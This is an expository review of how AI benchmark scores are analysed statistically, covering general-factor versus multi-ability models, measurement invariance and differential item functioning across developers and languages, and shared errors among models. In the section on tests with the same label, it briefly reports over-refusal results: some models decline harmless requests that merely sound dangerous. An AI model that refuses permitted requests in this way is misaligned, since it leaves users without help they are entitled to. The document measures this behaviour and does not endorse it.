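The three-factor model fitted the data poorly. Its comparative fit index was 0.70, where 1 is a perfect fit and researchers usually want at least 0.90. Burnell and colleagues expected a poor fit with so few AI models, and a Bayesian analysis that works better with small samples gave much the same three groups. But that analysis used the same 29 AI models, 17 of which came from two developers, OpenAI and Cohere.

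The same data contain a large general factor. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56, so the first principal component must explain at least (1 + 26 × 0.56)/27, or 58%, of the variance. The three factors also correlated with one another, at 0.22 to 0.51. A hierarchy would describe these results at least as well as three separate abilities.

Better evidence for separate abilities comes from instruction tuning, in which developers train a model to follow requests. Tuned models tended to score higher on reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) but lower on core language modelling (−0.50), which a single ability could not explain. An obvious cause is that this training rewards a model for useful answers instead of for predicting ordinary text. Today's leaderboards could not show this split because nearly all their models are instruction-tuned and their benchmarks do not measure raw text prediction.

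Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, found eight factors in the performance of 60 instruction-tuned models on 44 tasks. They gave the factors names such as general language understanding, long-document comprehension, specialised knowledge and graduate-level reasoning. They chose the number of factors using the Kaiser rule and a requirement that the factors explain 85% of the variance, then applied a varimax rotation. These methods favour several factors, so they would probably have given that result even if one general ability dominated.

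The eight factors were stable within this data set. When Maimon and colleagues removed 30% of the models at random, the factors rotated by less than 14 degrees, and removing any one task rotated them by at most 2.4 degrees. A few models or tasks are therefore unlikely to have produced the factors. This stability doesn't show that eight uncorrelated abilities describe the data better than a hierarchy does, because rotating a stable solution produces another that is equally stable.

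Some of the factors also look weak or ambiguous. No task loaded above 0.38 on the factor for social and ethical judgement, so that factor explained at most 14% of the variance in any task. Most of the factors grouped tasks with the same output format, such as picking a label or writing text. Another AI model, DeepSeek-R1, graded the written answers, so the writing tasks may have correlated partly because they had the same judge.

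Maimon and colleagues compared the factors with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers. Across 13 models, the average of the eight skill scores had a correlation of 0.73 with the ratings, while a plain average of the task scores had a higher one, about 0.86. They attribute the higher figure to a few tasks that resemble the website's questions. They also show two models with almost the same rating, 1322 and 1316, but quite different skill profiles. A single score would hide such a difference, though the ratings can't be used to confirm that the profiles are right.

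### Putting people and models on one scale

Different tasks are hard for people and for AI models, which is a problem for any index that scores both with a single number. Most people solve nearly all the grid puzzles in ARC-AGI but do little better than guessing on graduate-level science questions. Many models have done the opposite. If both tests measured a single ability, and more of it always meant a higher score, the group with more of it would score higher on both.

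A 2026 extension of the Epoch Capabilities Index uses four abilities. They correspond roughly to abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, long tasks that a model carries out as an agent, and older question-answering tests. The index assigns each ability a weight on each benchmark, so strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. By August 2026, the best models were above every human group in scientific knowledge, including committees of experts. On abstract puzzles, they were probably above the average person but below experts.

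The four-ability version predicted held-out scores much better than a one-ability version, but it relied heavily on assumptions. Only 6% of the possible scores were available, about six for each person or model type, and repeated runs of the analysis produced different sets of abilities. The runs agreed only after the researchers required experts to be at least as good as less skilled people at everything and assumed that each new release in a model series would probably improve on the last. Even then, four out of ten runs placed the human groups noticeably differently on agentic tasks.

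The fourth ability may mostly reflect when researchers ran the tests. The benchmarks that define it most clearly only have scores for models from mid-2024 or earlier, so nobody knows how current models would compare with people on them.

This does conflict with the one-ability view, but mainly for a population that includes people as well as models. People and language models are like two species with different strengths. Describing the differences between them could require several dimensions even if the models differed from one another along only one.

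### Rating what each question demands

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) avoid the problem of choosing factors by defining the dimensions in advance. Their method, ADeLe, has 18 scales for what a question can demand. Eleven cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, attention and understanding other minds, and five cover areas of knowledge. The last two cover how unusual a question is and how much work it involves. A rubric describes each level of demand from 0 to 5 or more.

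In a well-known puzzle, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. Working out where Sally will look for it may be level 4 for understanding other minds, but it is level 0 for quantitative reasoning. A language model applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks, and the researchers checked its ratings against human ratings.

Zhou and colleagues then tested 15 models and plotted how often each one succeeded at each level of each demand. A model gets a high score for an ability if it keeps succeeding until the demand for that ability is high. Suppose a model scores 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four abilities, and a question demands levels 0, 4, 1 and 0 of those abilities. The model will probably fail because its second ability is 2 and the question needs 4. Unlike in factor analysis, adding other models to the study would not change the first model's scores.

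The profiles support separate abilities in a way that counts of factors can't. Knowledge scores depended mostly on a model's size. Scores for logical and quantitative reasoning, and for understanding other minds, improved most in models that developers had trained to reason at length. Separating abilities is useful if different changes to a model improve different abilities, even if the abilities usually improve together.

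The profiles also help to predict which questions a model will get right. The accuracy of these predictions is measured by AUROC. Given one random question the model got right and one it got wrong, AUROC is the chance that the method rates the first as more likely to be answered correctly. Guessing would score 0.5. On tasks that were not in the method's training data, the ADeLe Team reports values from 0.73 for a small Llama model to 0.85 for GPT-4o. These figures alone don't show that the method needs 18 scales, since many hard questions are demanding in several ways at once.

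Defining 18 scales does not show that models differ in 18 ways. Zhou and colleagues found only moderate correlations between the scales, but they measured these across questions, such as whether questions that need more reasoning also tend to need more knowledge. A general factor depends on correlations across models, and a model that is strong on one scale could still be strong on all the others. Fifteen models from three families are too few to settle this.

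### Which disagreements are real

Much of the argument over whether models have one, three or eight abilities is about how to describe the same correlations. Those correlations alone can't settle the choice between a general factor and a set of rotated factors. The size of the general factor also depends partly on convention, which is why it can be given as either 64% or 48% for the same four tests.

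If there is only one ability, a model's general score should contain everything useful for predicting its results on a new test, apart from noise and quirks of that test. Zhu checked this on the frontier models of July 2026 by hiding each of four benchmarks for professional or agentic work in turn and predicting its scores from the other eleven.

A plain average of the other benchmarks explained 77.1% of the variance in the hidden scores, and three factors explained 80.8%. The extra factors removed about a sixth of the remaining error, and the 95% interval for the improvement excluded zero. The eight other benchmarks showed a similar gain. However, three factors predicted better than the single average with two linear methods but worse with two methods based on decision trees, which were less accurate overall.

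Zhu's parallel analysis kept only one factor in the same data. The results are compatible because a factor has to be fairly large to pass parallel analysis, but a much smaller one can still improve a prediction. When Zhu removed the trend over time and extracted three factors anyway, all four work benchmarks loaded on the same one. Two of the three correlations between factors were high (0.67 and 0.72). This looks like a hierarchy with a strong general factor and weaker group factors, though the loadings are uncertain.

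Krakauer argues for a stronger kind of separation, in which models gain one ability at the expense of another. After removing the first component from five tests taken by 19 models, Krakauer found that seven of the ten correlations between pairs of tests were negative, with an average of −0.24. The lowest was −0.80, between school mathematics (GSM8K) and graduate science questions (GPQA Diamond).

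The method produces these negative correlations automatically, so they are not evidence of trade-offs. The first component weighted the five tests almost equally, so removing it leaves each model with scores that add up to roughly zero. A model that is above zero on one test has to be below zero on others. If the remaining scores vary equally on every test, the average correlation between *k* tests is −1/(*k* − 1), or −0.25 for five tests.

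The pairs that stayed positively correlated without the general factor are more informative. Competition mathematics still correlated with graduate science (0.59), and school mathematics with a programming test (0.53). The same two pairs had the highest correlations, 0.86 and 0.90, when Krakauer removed the time trend but left the general factor in. This supports two groups of abilities below a general one, but not a trade-off between them.

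### Whether models are becoming less alike

Krakauer also claims that the general factor has weakened as developers have begun to specialise. The evidence is an analysis of four tests (MMLU, GSM8K, MATH and HumanEval) in four periods:

| Release period | Models | Average correlation | First component's share | Second eigenvalue as reported | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% | 1.24 | 0.83 |
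| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% | 1.88 | 1.41 |

The share of variance explained by the first factor falls from 92% to 64% as reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 arrive, and Krakauer suggests that a second factor may be appearing. But the eigenvalues reported for the last period are impossible, because the eigenvalues for four tests must add up to 4. A 64% share makes the largest 2.56, and adding the second, 1.88, gives 4.44.

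The cause seems to be that the formula divides by the number of models, *n*, when standardising the scores, but by *n* − 1 when calculating correlations. This makes every eigenvalue too large by a factor of *n*/(*n* − 1), or 4/3 for four models. The corrected second eigenvalue is 1.41, and the total no longer exceeds 4. The shares are unaffected because the error cancels out.

The first component's 64% share of the variance is close to the average of about 60% for random scores from four models on four tests. With only four models, the correlation between two unrelated tests has a standard deviation of 0.58, so large correlations often occur by chance. A second eigenvalue above 1 is also common by chance, because four models can produce at most three components, whose eigenvalues average 1.33.

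The data from the last period therefore can't show whether a general factor was still present. If two tests correlate at 0.43 across four models, the 95% interval for the true correlation runs from about −0.91 to 0.98.

The earlier fall, from 92% to 80%, is based on eight models in the first period and seven in the second. The first component passes parallel analysis in both periods, so the general factor was still present. Krakauer attributes the fall to real differences in how developers built their models. But with so few models, the difference between correlations of 0.90 and 0.73 for any one pair of tests could easily be due to chance. The average score also rose between the two periods, from 59% to 80% on a version with five tests, which left less room for strong models to differ.

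Evidence about the models of 2026 is limited and mixed. Maimon and colleagues derived factors from 48 earlier models and used them to describe up to 12 newer ones. The average squared error rose from 0.10 to between 0.32 and 0.42, which could mean that newer models have different profiles, but the earlier models were bound to fit better because the factors were derived from them. By contrast, Claude's weakness in mathematics relative to its general score has almost disappeared in some recent versions, making its profile more like those of its competitors. Zhu's data show that profiles still differed somewhat in July 2026, but data from a single date can't show a trend.

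A smaller first component would not by itself show that models are specialising, even in a sample of many more models. The component's share of the variance also falls when models differ less in general ability, as they would if the leading developers caught up with one another. This can happen even if the models' profiles of strengths are no more different than before. To detect specialisation, researchers would have to compare the size of the subject-specific differences from year to year, using the same unsaturated tests on models of similar age.

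## Whether a test measures the same thing in every model

A table of benchmark scores does not show how each model got its score. Suppose four models take the same chemistry benchmark. One works out the answers, and another remembers many of the questions from its training text. A third knows the chemistry but writes its answers in a form that the scoring program can't read, and the fourth refuses every question that mentions a poison. Only the first model's score is a good measure of its ability in chemistry.

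A strong common factor does not rule out this problem, which can even make the factor look stronger. A model that often breaks formatting rules will lose marks on every test with strict rules, so scores on those tests will correlate even if the abilities they are meant to measure are unrelated. The factor would then partly reflect how well models follow formatting rules, as the factor in mice might have reflected fear.

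### Equal ability, unequal scores

A test has measurement invariance if it relates to the underlying ability in the same way in every group that takes it. Adding one term to the equation for a single factor makes this more exact:

score = τ + λ*g* + *e*

The new term, τ, is the expected score of a model with average ability. Under strong invariance, the loading λ, the expected score τ and the spread of the test-specific part *e* are the same for every developer's models. *Position* (2025), which argues against giving AI models tests designed for people, also describes a weaker form, metric invariance, in which only the loadings have to match. A test with only metric invariance can be used to compare one developer's models with each other, but not to compare them fairly with another developer's, because models of equal ability from different developers could have different expected scores.

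The corresponding problem for a single question is differential item functioning (DIF), in which test-takers of equal ability from different groups have different chances of answering correctly. Suppose two equally able models come from different developers, and a question asks for the answer as a filled-in table. If only the first model was trained on that format, it might have a 70% chance of answering correctly while the second has a 45% chance.

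In one-parameter item response theory, ability minus difficulty equals ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), which is 0.85 for the first model and −0.20 for the second. Their abilities are equal, so the question must be 1.05 units harder for the second model. If one question in ten uses this format, the second model's total will be 2.5 percentage points lower than the first's.

If every question uses the format, the gap will be 25 points, but a search for DIF will probably find nothing. Researchers usually estimate ability from the test itself, so they would conclude that the second model was less able. No single question would stand out. The method can detect questions that behave differently from the rest of a test, but not a flaw that all the questions share.

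DIF doesn't prove that a question is unfair, either. Claude models are relatively strong at software engineering, so coding questions in a mixed test would favour them over other models with the same total score. But there are good reasons to include coding in a test of general ability. Whether the advantage counts as bias depends on what the test is supposed to measure.

### Tests with the same label

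Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, checked whether tests that claim to measure the same thing rank models in the same order. They ran 53 models from 31 families on 56 benchmarks, which they grouped by the concept each claims to measure. Seventeen covered capabilities (reasoning, knowledge, comprehension and summarisation), and 39 covered safety (seven concepts, including bias, privacy and refusal). Desai and colleagues dropped four benchmarks that barely separated the models and four on which formatting problems had distorted the rankings, which left 48.

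Excluding summarisation, the average correlation between capability tests was the same whether or not they shared a label. If the labels are accurate, two reasoning tests should correlate more strongly with each other than a reasoning test does with a knowledge test.

The answers to individual questions also gave no sign that reasoning and knowledge tests measure different things. For each pair of tests, Desai and colleagues compared an IRT model that gave each AI model one ability for both tests with another that gave it a separate ability for each. They measured how well each version predicted hidden answers by AUROC, on which guessing scores 0.5. Separate abilities raised AUROC by 0.011 for a reasoning test paired with a knowledge test, compared with 0.016 for two reasoning tests and 0.002 for two knowledge tests.

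We would expect this result if models differ mainly in one general ability, but the test conditions may have contributed to it. Models could write only five tokens (short pieces of text) to answer a multiple-choice question, so most had no room to reason step by step. Desai and colleagues also did not remove the general factor before comparing the labels, so they could have missed a smaller difference between reasoning and knowledge.

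Safety tests with the same label correlated less with each other than capability tests with the same label did, by 0.29 on average, and many of the correlations for refusal, bias and safety detection (recognising unsafe text) were close to zero or negative. Allowing for separate abilities improved predictions by 0.032 for two safety tests with the same label and by 0.012 for two capability tests. Desai and colleagues don't take this as evidence that the safety tests are badly made, since a label such as "bias" may cover several things.

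Refusal and over-refusal did behave as their labels suggest. Over-refusal tests give models harmless requests that sound dangerous, and a model does well by answering them. Models that refused more harmful requests tended to do worse on these tests, with an average correlation of −0.42. Treating refusal and over-refusal as separate abilities also improved predictions by 0.062, more than for any other pair of labels.

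Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability tests than with safety tests under other labels, but only by 0.04 on average. BBQ, a bias test, is a clearer case, because the average correlation of BBQ accuracy was 0.15 higher with reasoning tests than with other bias tests. One BBQ question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together, and asks which of them is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model might choose John because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly, so the same low score can indicate prejudice in one model and weak reasoning in another. Of the bias tests among these benchmarks, only BBQ appeared in the release reports for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

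### How much the format matters

Desai and colleagues also tested whether two benchmarks agree more if they share a concept or if they share a scoring format. The formats were multiple choice, short answers that had to match a key exactly, and longer answers graded by another AI model. In a regression that predicted the correlation between two benchmarks, the coefficient was 0.275 for shared format and 0.138 for shared concept. When they combined the first two formats and compared only AI-graded tests with all others, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and the one for concept fell to −0.058.

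This comparison probably overstates the effect of format, because all the tests with an AI grader were about refusals. The reasoning and comprehension tests used other formats, and their scores would correlate regardless of format if models differ in general ability. The regression may have attributed some of that correlation to shared format.

Bias tests provide a cleaner comparison, since several of them have separate versions for race and gender. If the tests measured racial bias and gender bias, two different gender tests should correlate more strongly than the race and gender versions of one test. Instead, the correlation between versions of the same test was, on average, 0.72 higher than the correlation between different tests of the same type of bias.

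The main results did not depend much on the age of the models or the choice of AI grader. Desai and colleagues repeated nine checks on models released before October 2024 and on later ones. Eight held in both groups, and the ninth had the same direction but was no longer statistically clear. All nine held when a different AI model regraded four of the benchmarks.

### The same questions in other languages

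In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) tested whether a question's difficulty and discrimination stay the same when the language changes. They gave 102 models the same 250 school mathematics problems in 11 languages, and 103 models the same 400 questions from the MMLU exam in seven languages. They then estimated each question's difficulty and discrimination separately for each language.

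Question difficulty was fairly stable across languages, with an average rank correlation between two languages of 0.50 for the mathematics problems and 0.52 for MMLU. For discrimination, the average correlation was only about 0.10 on both benchmarks. Random error probably doesn't explain this, because estimates from two separate halves of the models agreed well within one language. Discrimination plays the same role for a question as a loading does for a test, so these benchmarks may lack even metric invariance across languages.

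Dhar and colleagues then looked for individual questions whose difficulty had shifted relative to English. A language such as Swahili is harder overall for most models, so the researchers first put difficulties in the two languages on the same scale. As anchors, they used the quarter of questions whose difficulty rank changed least across languages. A remaining question showed DIF if its difficulty still differed between English and the other language after this adjustment.

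On average, 48.3% of the mathematics problems tested and 31.8% of the MMLU questions had shifted in difficulty. The average shift in the mathematics problems was 1.14 units, slightly more than in the invented table-format example. A shift that large in the harder direction would lower a model's chance of solving a problem from 50% in English to 24%. The percentages exclude the anchors, so they describe the less stable three quarters of each benchmark.

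Rankings of models were more consistent across languages than the parameters of individual questions. Dhar and colleagues used the one-parameter model to select half of the questions in one language, then ranked new models by their scores on those questions in another language. These rankings correlated with the rankings from all the questions in that second language at 0.95 for mathematics and 0.88 for MMLU. All the models had fewer than 20 billion parameters, so larger ones may be more or less consistent across languages.

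### The same questions for different developers

In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) tested for differential item functioning (DIF) between models from two frontier developers. They analysed results on HarmBench, a set of requests that a model should refuse, for 81 models from a leaderboard run at Stanford University, including 21 from OpenAI and 11 from Anthropic.

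Stewart and colleagues sorted the models into three bands by their overall tendency to refuse. Within each band, they compared how often the two developers' models passed each question, then combined the results across bands using the Mantel–Haenszel method. They also simulated 5,000 tables of results in which the developer made no difference, and chose a cutoff that only 5% of those tables would exceed on one or more questions. In the real data, 13 of 398 questions exceeded it.

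Scoring direct requests, requests inside a longer scenario, and requests for copyrighted text separately left only one question above the cutoff. Refusals of copyright requests correlated with refusals of the other two types at only 0.45 and 0.60, perhaps because reproducing a text also depends on whether the model has memorised it. Two models with the same total could therefore differ in which types of request they refused, which may explain most of the 13 flags.

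Finding no differential item functioning (DIF) between developers doesn't show that their models are alike. If Anthropic's models treated all copyright requests differently from OpenAI's, the separate copyright score would account for the difference, and no single question would stand out. Groups of models can also differ in average score without any question showing DIF. Closed models passed 78% of questions on average and openly available models passed 51%, but no question exceeded the DIF cutoff once Stewart and colleagues had matched the models on their overall tendency to refuse.

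For capability tests, the best evidence covers only open models. In *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, Zheng and Yang (2026) studied five benchmarks and five model families (Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Phi and Mistral). They split the people and organisations that had uploaded the models into two halves. Using the models from one half, they estimated how much each question favoured some families over others after adjusting for the models' abilities. They then kept the half of the questions that showed the least favouritism and used them to score the models from the other half of the uploaders.

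The overall rankings hardly changed, but many models with close scores swapped places. On four of the five benchmarks, the selected questions reversed the order of 31 to 47% of the pairs of models from different families that had scored within one percentage point of each other. Random sets with the same number of questions and similar difficulty reversed 11 to 25% of those pairs. On the fifth benchmark, WinoGrande, the selected questions reversed no more pairs than random ones did.

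Differences between families explain only part of this. Pairs from the same family also swapped places about 10 percentage points more often than expected, and the excess was 7 to 18 points greater for pairs from different families. No family gained on every benchmark. These results are a good reason to ignore a lead of less than one point, but they don't suggest that standard benchmarks consistently favour one family.

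### What differs when models take a test

**Refusals can count as errors.** Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 666 of 1,000 questions from WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone make weapons or attack computers. Desai and colleagues counted each refusal as wrong, so the model could score at most 33.4%, however much it knew. The same refusals make Claude look ignorant if WMDP is used to measure knowledge, but safe if it is used to measure safety.

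**Prompts and system instructions affect whether a program can read the answers.** Desai and colleagues asked Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, to classify online comments. A program could score almost all of its answers when a system instruction told it to answer only "True" or "False", but almost none without that instruction. Another of their instructions told models to give a single word, but 52 of the 1,000 questions asked for a two-step route such as "west north". A model could get those questions right only by ignoring the instruction, and 47 of the 53 models got all 52 wrong.

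Prompts can also change rankings. Desai and colleagues tested models without worked examples, whereas HELM, the Stanford evaluation project behind the HarmBench results, includes them in its prompts. When Desai and colleagues compared their scores with HELM's on 14 shared benchmarks, the average rank correlation was 0.74 on ten of them, but 0.25 on the four where formatting caused the most trouble. Only three models had taken both versions, so these figures are rough.

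Two evaluators can score the same test differently. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, compared the MMLU results of 22 models on two leaderboards. One recorded the probability that a model gave to the right option, and the other recorded whether its written answer was correct. If a model gives the right option a probability of 40% and each of the other three 20%, it gets 0.4 on the first leaderboard and will usually get full marks on the second. Estimates of ability tended to be higher on the second leaderboard. Most of the average gap disappeared when Takayama and Shimizu counted the most probable option as the model's answer, but differences remained for particular models and subjects, with some estimates higher on the first leaderboard and others higher on the second.

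**Small token budgets can understate a model's ability.** In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested three generations of OpenAI models and three of Anthropic models at the UK's AI Security Institute. They allowed up to 5 million tokens per attempt on Humanity's Last Exam, where a typical limit is 64,000, and up to 10 million on FrontierMath, where the usual limit is 1 million. Scores on both tests kept rising as budgets grew well past the usual limits. Newer models generally scored higher at large budgets, so a small fixed budget can also understate progress between generations.

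A larger token budget raised scores much less on some benchmarks than on others. Letting a model submit more than one answer helped on every benchmark. Telling it whether each answer was right helped most on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing models at matched budgets over a wide range.

**Tools can change what a test requires.** On a mathematics problem, a model that can run code may need to write a correct program, while a model without tools has to do the calculation itself. McFadyen and colleagues gave every model the same tools on each benchmark, which makes their comparisons fairer but does not show how much the tools raised the scores.

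**Training can make a model familiar with a test without showing it the questions.** *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a way to select training documents that resemble benchmark examples. Models trained on those documents did better on the benchmarks, even though the researchers had removed the test questions from the training data. Some of the improvement could be real ability, since a model trained on text about a subject learns the subject as well as the style of its exams.

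One remedy is to give every model the same practice before the test. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) did this with two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and MathQA. The models' rankings on the two sets agreed more closely after practice. Some disagreement between related tests may therefore come from unequal familiarity rather than differences in ability.

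### How to check a benchmark across developers

These studies suggest a procedure, and researchers have carried out most of its steps somewhere:

1. Test every model with the same prompts, tools and budgets, and record refusals and unreadable answers separately from wrong ones. McFadyen and colleagues matched budgets for two developers. Desai and colleagues gave all their models the same instructions on each benchmark but counted refusals as errors.
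2. Keep each model's result on every question, because totals can't reveal DIF. Desai and colleagues have published theirs, and *Every Eval Ever* (2026) describes a shared repository that stores results from many evaluations in one format.
3. Choose anchor questions that seem to work in the same way for every developer's models, and estimate ability from those. Zheng and Yang did this for open models, repeating the selection three times. Stewart and colleagues used all the questions, because they doubted that they had enough models to choose anchors reliably.
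4. Compare models of equal estimated ability on each question. Stewart and colleagues did this for OpenAI and Anthropic on HarmBench.
5. Repeat the analysis on models that played no part in choosing the questions, and see whether any conclusion changes without the questions that show DIF. Zheng and Yang did both for open models.
6. Check whether whole benchmarks have the same loadings for each developer's models. Confirmatory factor analysis, in which the researcher specifies the factors in advance, can do this by comparing a version with equal loadings to one in which they differ by developer. None of the factor studies discussed so far made this comparison. Kearns also warns that the usual significance tests for factor models may not apply to AI models as they do to people.

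The main obstacle is the small number of models. Suppose 21 models from one developer each have a 70% chance of answering a question correctly, and 11 equally able models from another developer each have a 45% chance. The standard error of the difference is about 18 percentage points, so researchers would usually fail to detect the 25-point gap. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, they would need nearly 60 independent models from each developer, or about 160 from each if they corrected for testing 398 questions at once. The 13 questions that Stewart and colleagues flagged must have shown gaps much larger than 25 points.

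Running the same models many times doesn't solve this problem because, as Takayama and Shimizu point out, repeated answers make each model's result more precise but do not add independent models. But repeated answers are enough to find out why two particular models differ. An evaluator could write a question in two formats, one asking for a table and one for a sentence, and give each version to both models 200 times. The gap between the models would have a standard error of about 5 points in each format. If a 25-point gap in the first format disappeared in the second, the evaluator would know that the format caused it, without having to estimate either model's general ability.

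## Whether models from different developers make the same mistakes

Factor analysis uses only the differences between models' scores, so it cannot detect a mistake that every model makes. Before they start, analysts usually remove questions that all models fail. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) collected answers from 114 models to 20,986 questions and dropped 1,685 (8%) on which every text-generating model gave the same answer. Most of those answers were right, but the same filter would also remove questions that every model got wrong in the same way. Researchers who study shared failures therefore need other measures.

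### Three measures of shared failure

The joint failure rate is the share of questions that two or more models all get wrong. It can rise simply because some questions are harder than others. Two models that each fail 20% of questions would both fail 4% of them if their errors were independent. That rises to 8% (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.5) if all their errors fall in the harder half of the test but are independent within that half.

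Agreement when both are wrong measures how often two models chose the same wrong option on the questions that both failed.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, combined both kinds of overlap in one number. Observed agreement is the share of questions on which two models give the same answer, right or wrong. Chance agreement depends on their accuracies, *a*₁ and *a*₂, and on the number of options, *k*:

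chance agreement = *a*₁*a*₂ + (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂) / (*k* − 1)

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The result is 0 if the models agree as often as independent models with the same accuracies would, and 1 if they always agree. An older measure, error consistency, counts two different wrong answers as agreement. The new measure counts them as disagreement, and it can also use the probability a model gives to each option instead of just its final choice.

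The table applies the three measures to two models that each fail 20% of four-option questions.

| How the errors arise | Joint failure rate | Agreement when both are wrong | Chance-adjusted similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently, on any question | 4% | 33% | 0 |
| Independently, but only in the harder half | 8% | 33% | 0.15 |
| Only in the harder half, always with the same wrong option | 8% | 100% | 0.31 |

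The second row shows why a similarity above zero is weak evidence of a shared flaw. Differences in difficulty are enough to produce it.

### What the first large studies found

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers from two public leaderboards, one run by Hugging Face and the other part of Stanford's HELM project. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer far more often than if they had chosen at random.

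| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Agreement when both are wrong | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 0.42 | 0.13 |
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 0.60 | 0.33 |

More accurate models agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different developers. In a regression on the HELM data, agreement was about 13 percentage points higher for two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average. Having the same developer added 2 points. On the Hugging Face data, the same difference in accuracy added 5 points, a shared developer added 7, and a shared base architecture added another 8.

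Goel and colleagues found the same trend in 130 models. They sorted the models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model only with those from other developers in its band. Similarity rose steadily from the weakest band to the strongest.

These models are now old. The newest models in Kim and colleagues' separate test on job applications included Llama 3.3 and the October 2024 version of Claude Sonnet. Models have become much more accurate since then, so if more accurate models still share more of their errors, today's models should share even more.

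### Newer models

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports on models used as judges to choose the better of two answers. On the RewardBench benchmark, the errors of frontier judges from different developers correlated at 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among Google's Gemini judges. The errors of a frontier judge and an open-weight one correlated at only 0.07. This fits the earlier findings that accurate models share more errors and that having different developers makes little difference.

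*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) also found that errors were only slightly more correlated within model families than between them. Among 15 models, the correlations on a mixture of standard benchmarks were 0.53 within families and 0.46 between them. On a harder exam, they were 0.40 and 0.38.

Correlations between pairs cannot show how often a whole group fails together, as Chen proved. A four-question example with three models, A, B and C, is enough to see why:

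| Question | Models that fail in case 1 | Models that fail in case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B and C | A and B |
| 2 | A | A and C |
| 3 | B | B and C |
| 4 | C | None |

In both cases, each model fails two questions and each pair fails together on exactly one, so the pairwise correlations are identical. But all three models fail together on a quarter of the questions in case 1 and on none in case 2.

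Chen then directly measured how often 67 models from 21 developers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all failed the same problem. This happened on 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, or 5.2% (95% interval 3.0% to 8.1%). A statistical model in which one common factor produced the correlations between pairs of AI models predicted 2.1% of problems. Giving each pair its own correlation raised the prediction only to 2.3%. A single general ability plus independent noise therefore does not account for all of these shared failures.

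However, the gap between 2.3% and 5.2% is only about ten problems, and mistakes in the answer key or the scoring program could account for several of them. An earlier version of the study's scoring program misjudged the accuracy of one verbose model, Llama-4-Maverick, by 26 percentage points.

Joint failure was higher on programming tasks (7.9%) and on graduate science questions without answer options (12.7%). Answer options hide joint failures because some model will usually guess right. If 67 models each guessed independently among four options, the chance of all being wrong would be less than one in 200 million.

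*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found that better models had less in common, the opposite of what Kim and colleagues found. It scored models on 62 tasks with a measure called fidelity deviation. The deviations of the two best models, Claude and Gemini, correlated at only 0.12, while those of a weaker group correlated at 0.90. However, the weaker models were all near the maximum deviation, and this shared limit may have made them look alike.

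### Hard questions or shared blind spots

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reanalysed the leaderboard data using a baseline that gives every answer option its own difficulty in a one-dimensional IRT model. When only the variation that the IRT model failed to predict was compared, the correlations between AI models shrank sharply, and some became slightly negative.

Goel and colleagues had dismissed question difficulty as the reason similarity rises with capability, because similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions. The reanalysis was about the total amount of similarity, so both findings could be right.

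The reanalysis is weaker evidence against shared mistakes than it looks, because its method automatically removes most of the average correlation between models. It estimates each option's difficulty from the models' answers, so the predicted number of models that choose an option is close to the actual number, and the prediction errors for that option add up to roughly zero across models. With 72 models, this forces the average correlation to about −1/71, or −0.01, however many mistakes they share. The analysis can still show that some models resemble one another more than they resemble the rest, but it cannot distinguish a mistake that all of them make from a very difficult question.

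Jo and colleagues demonstrated the problem when they analysed only OpenAI's models and found correlations that were little more than noise. As they added other developers' models, OpenAI's began to look alike. They got the same result with 57 simple programs trained to predict people's incomes. The 40 programs of one type seemed unrelated until other types were added to the analysis. Jo and colleagues concluded that shared mistakes are hardest to measure where they are most common, and said that their data could not show whether the HELM models share many mistakes.

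A measure of difficulty that doesn't come from AI models would help explain shared mistakes. If people find a question easy and every model fails it, the models probably share a weakness. If people also fail it and choose the same wrong option, the question itself is more likely to be the cause.

### Wrong answer keys

Sometimes a model is right but is marked wrong because of an error in the answer key. One arithmetic question Land and Bikel examined is how many apples two neighbours eat in 30 days if each eats four a day. The key gives 150. The correct answer, 240, is not among the options, so a model that works it out correctly can match the key only by luck.

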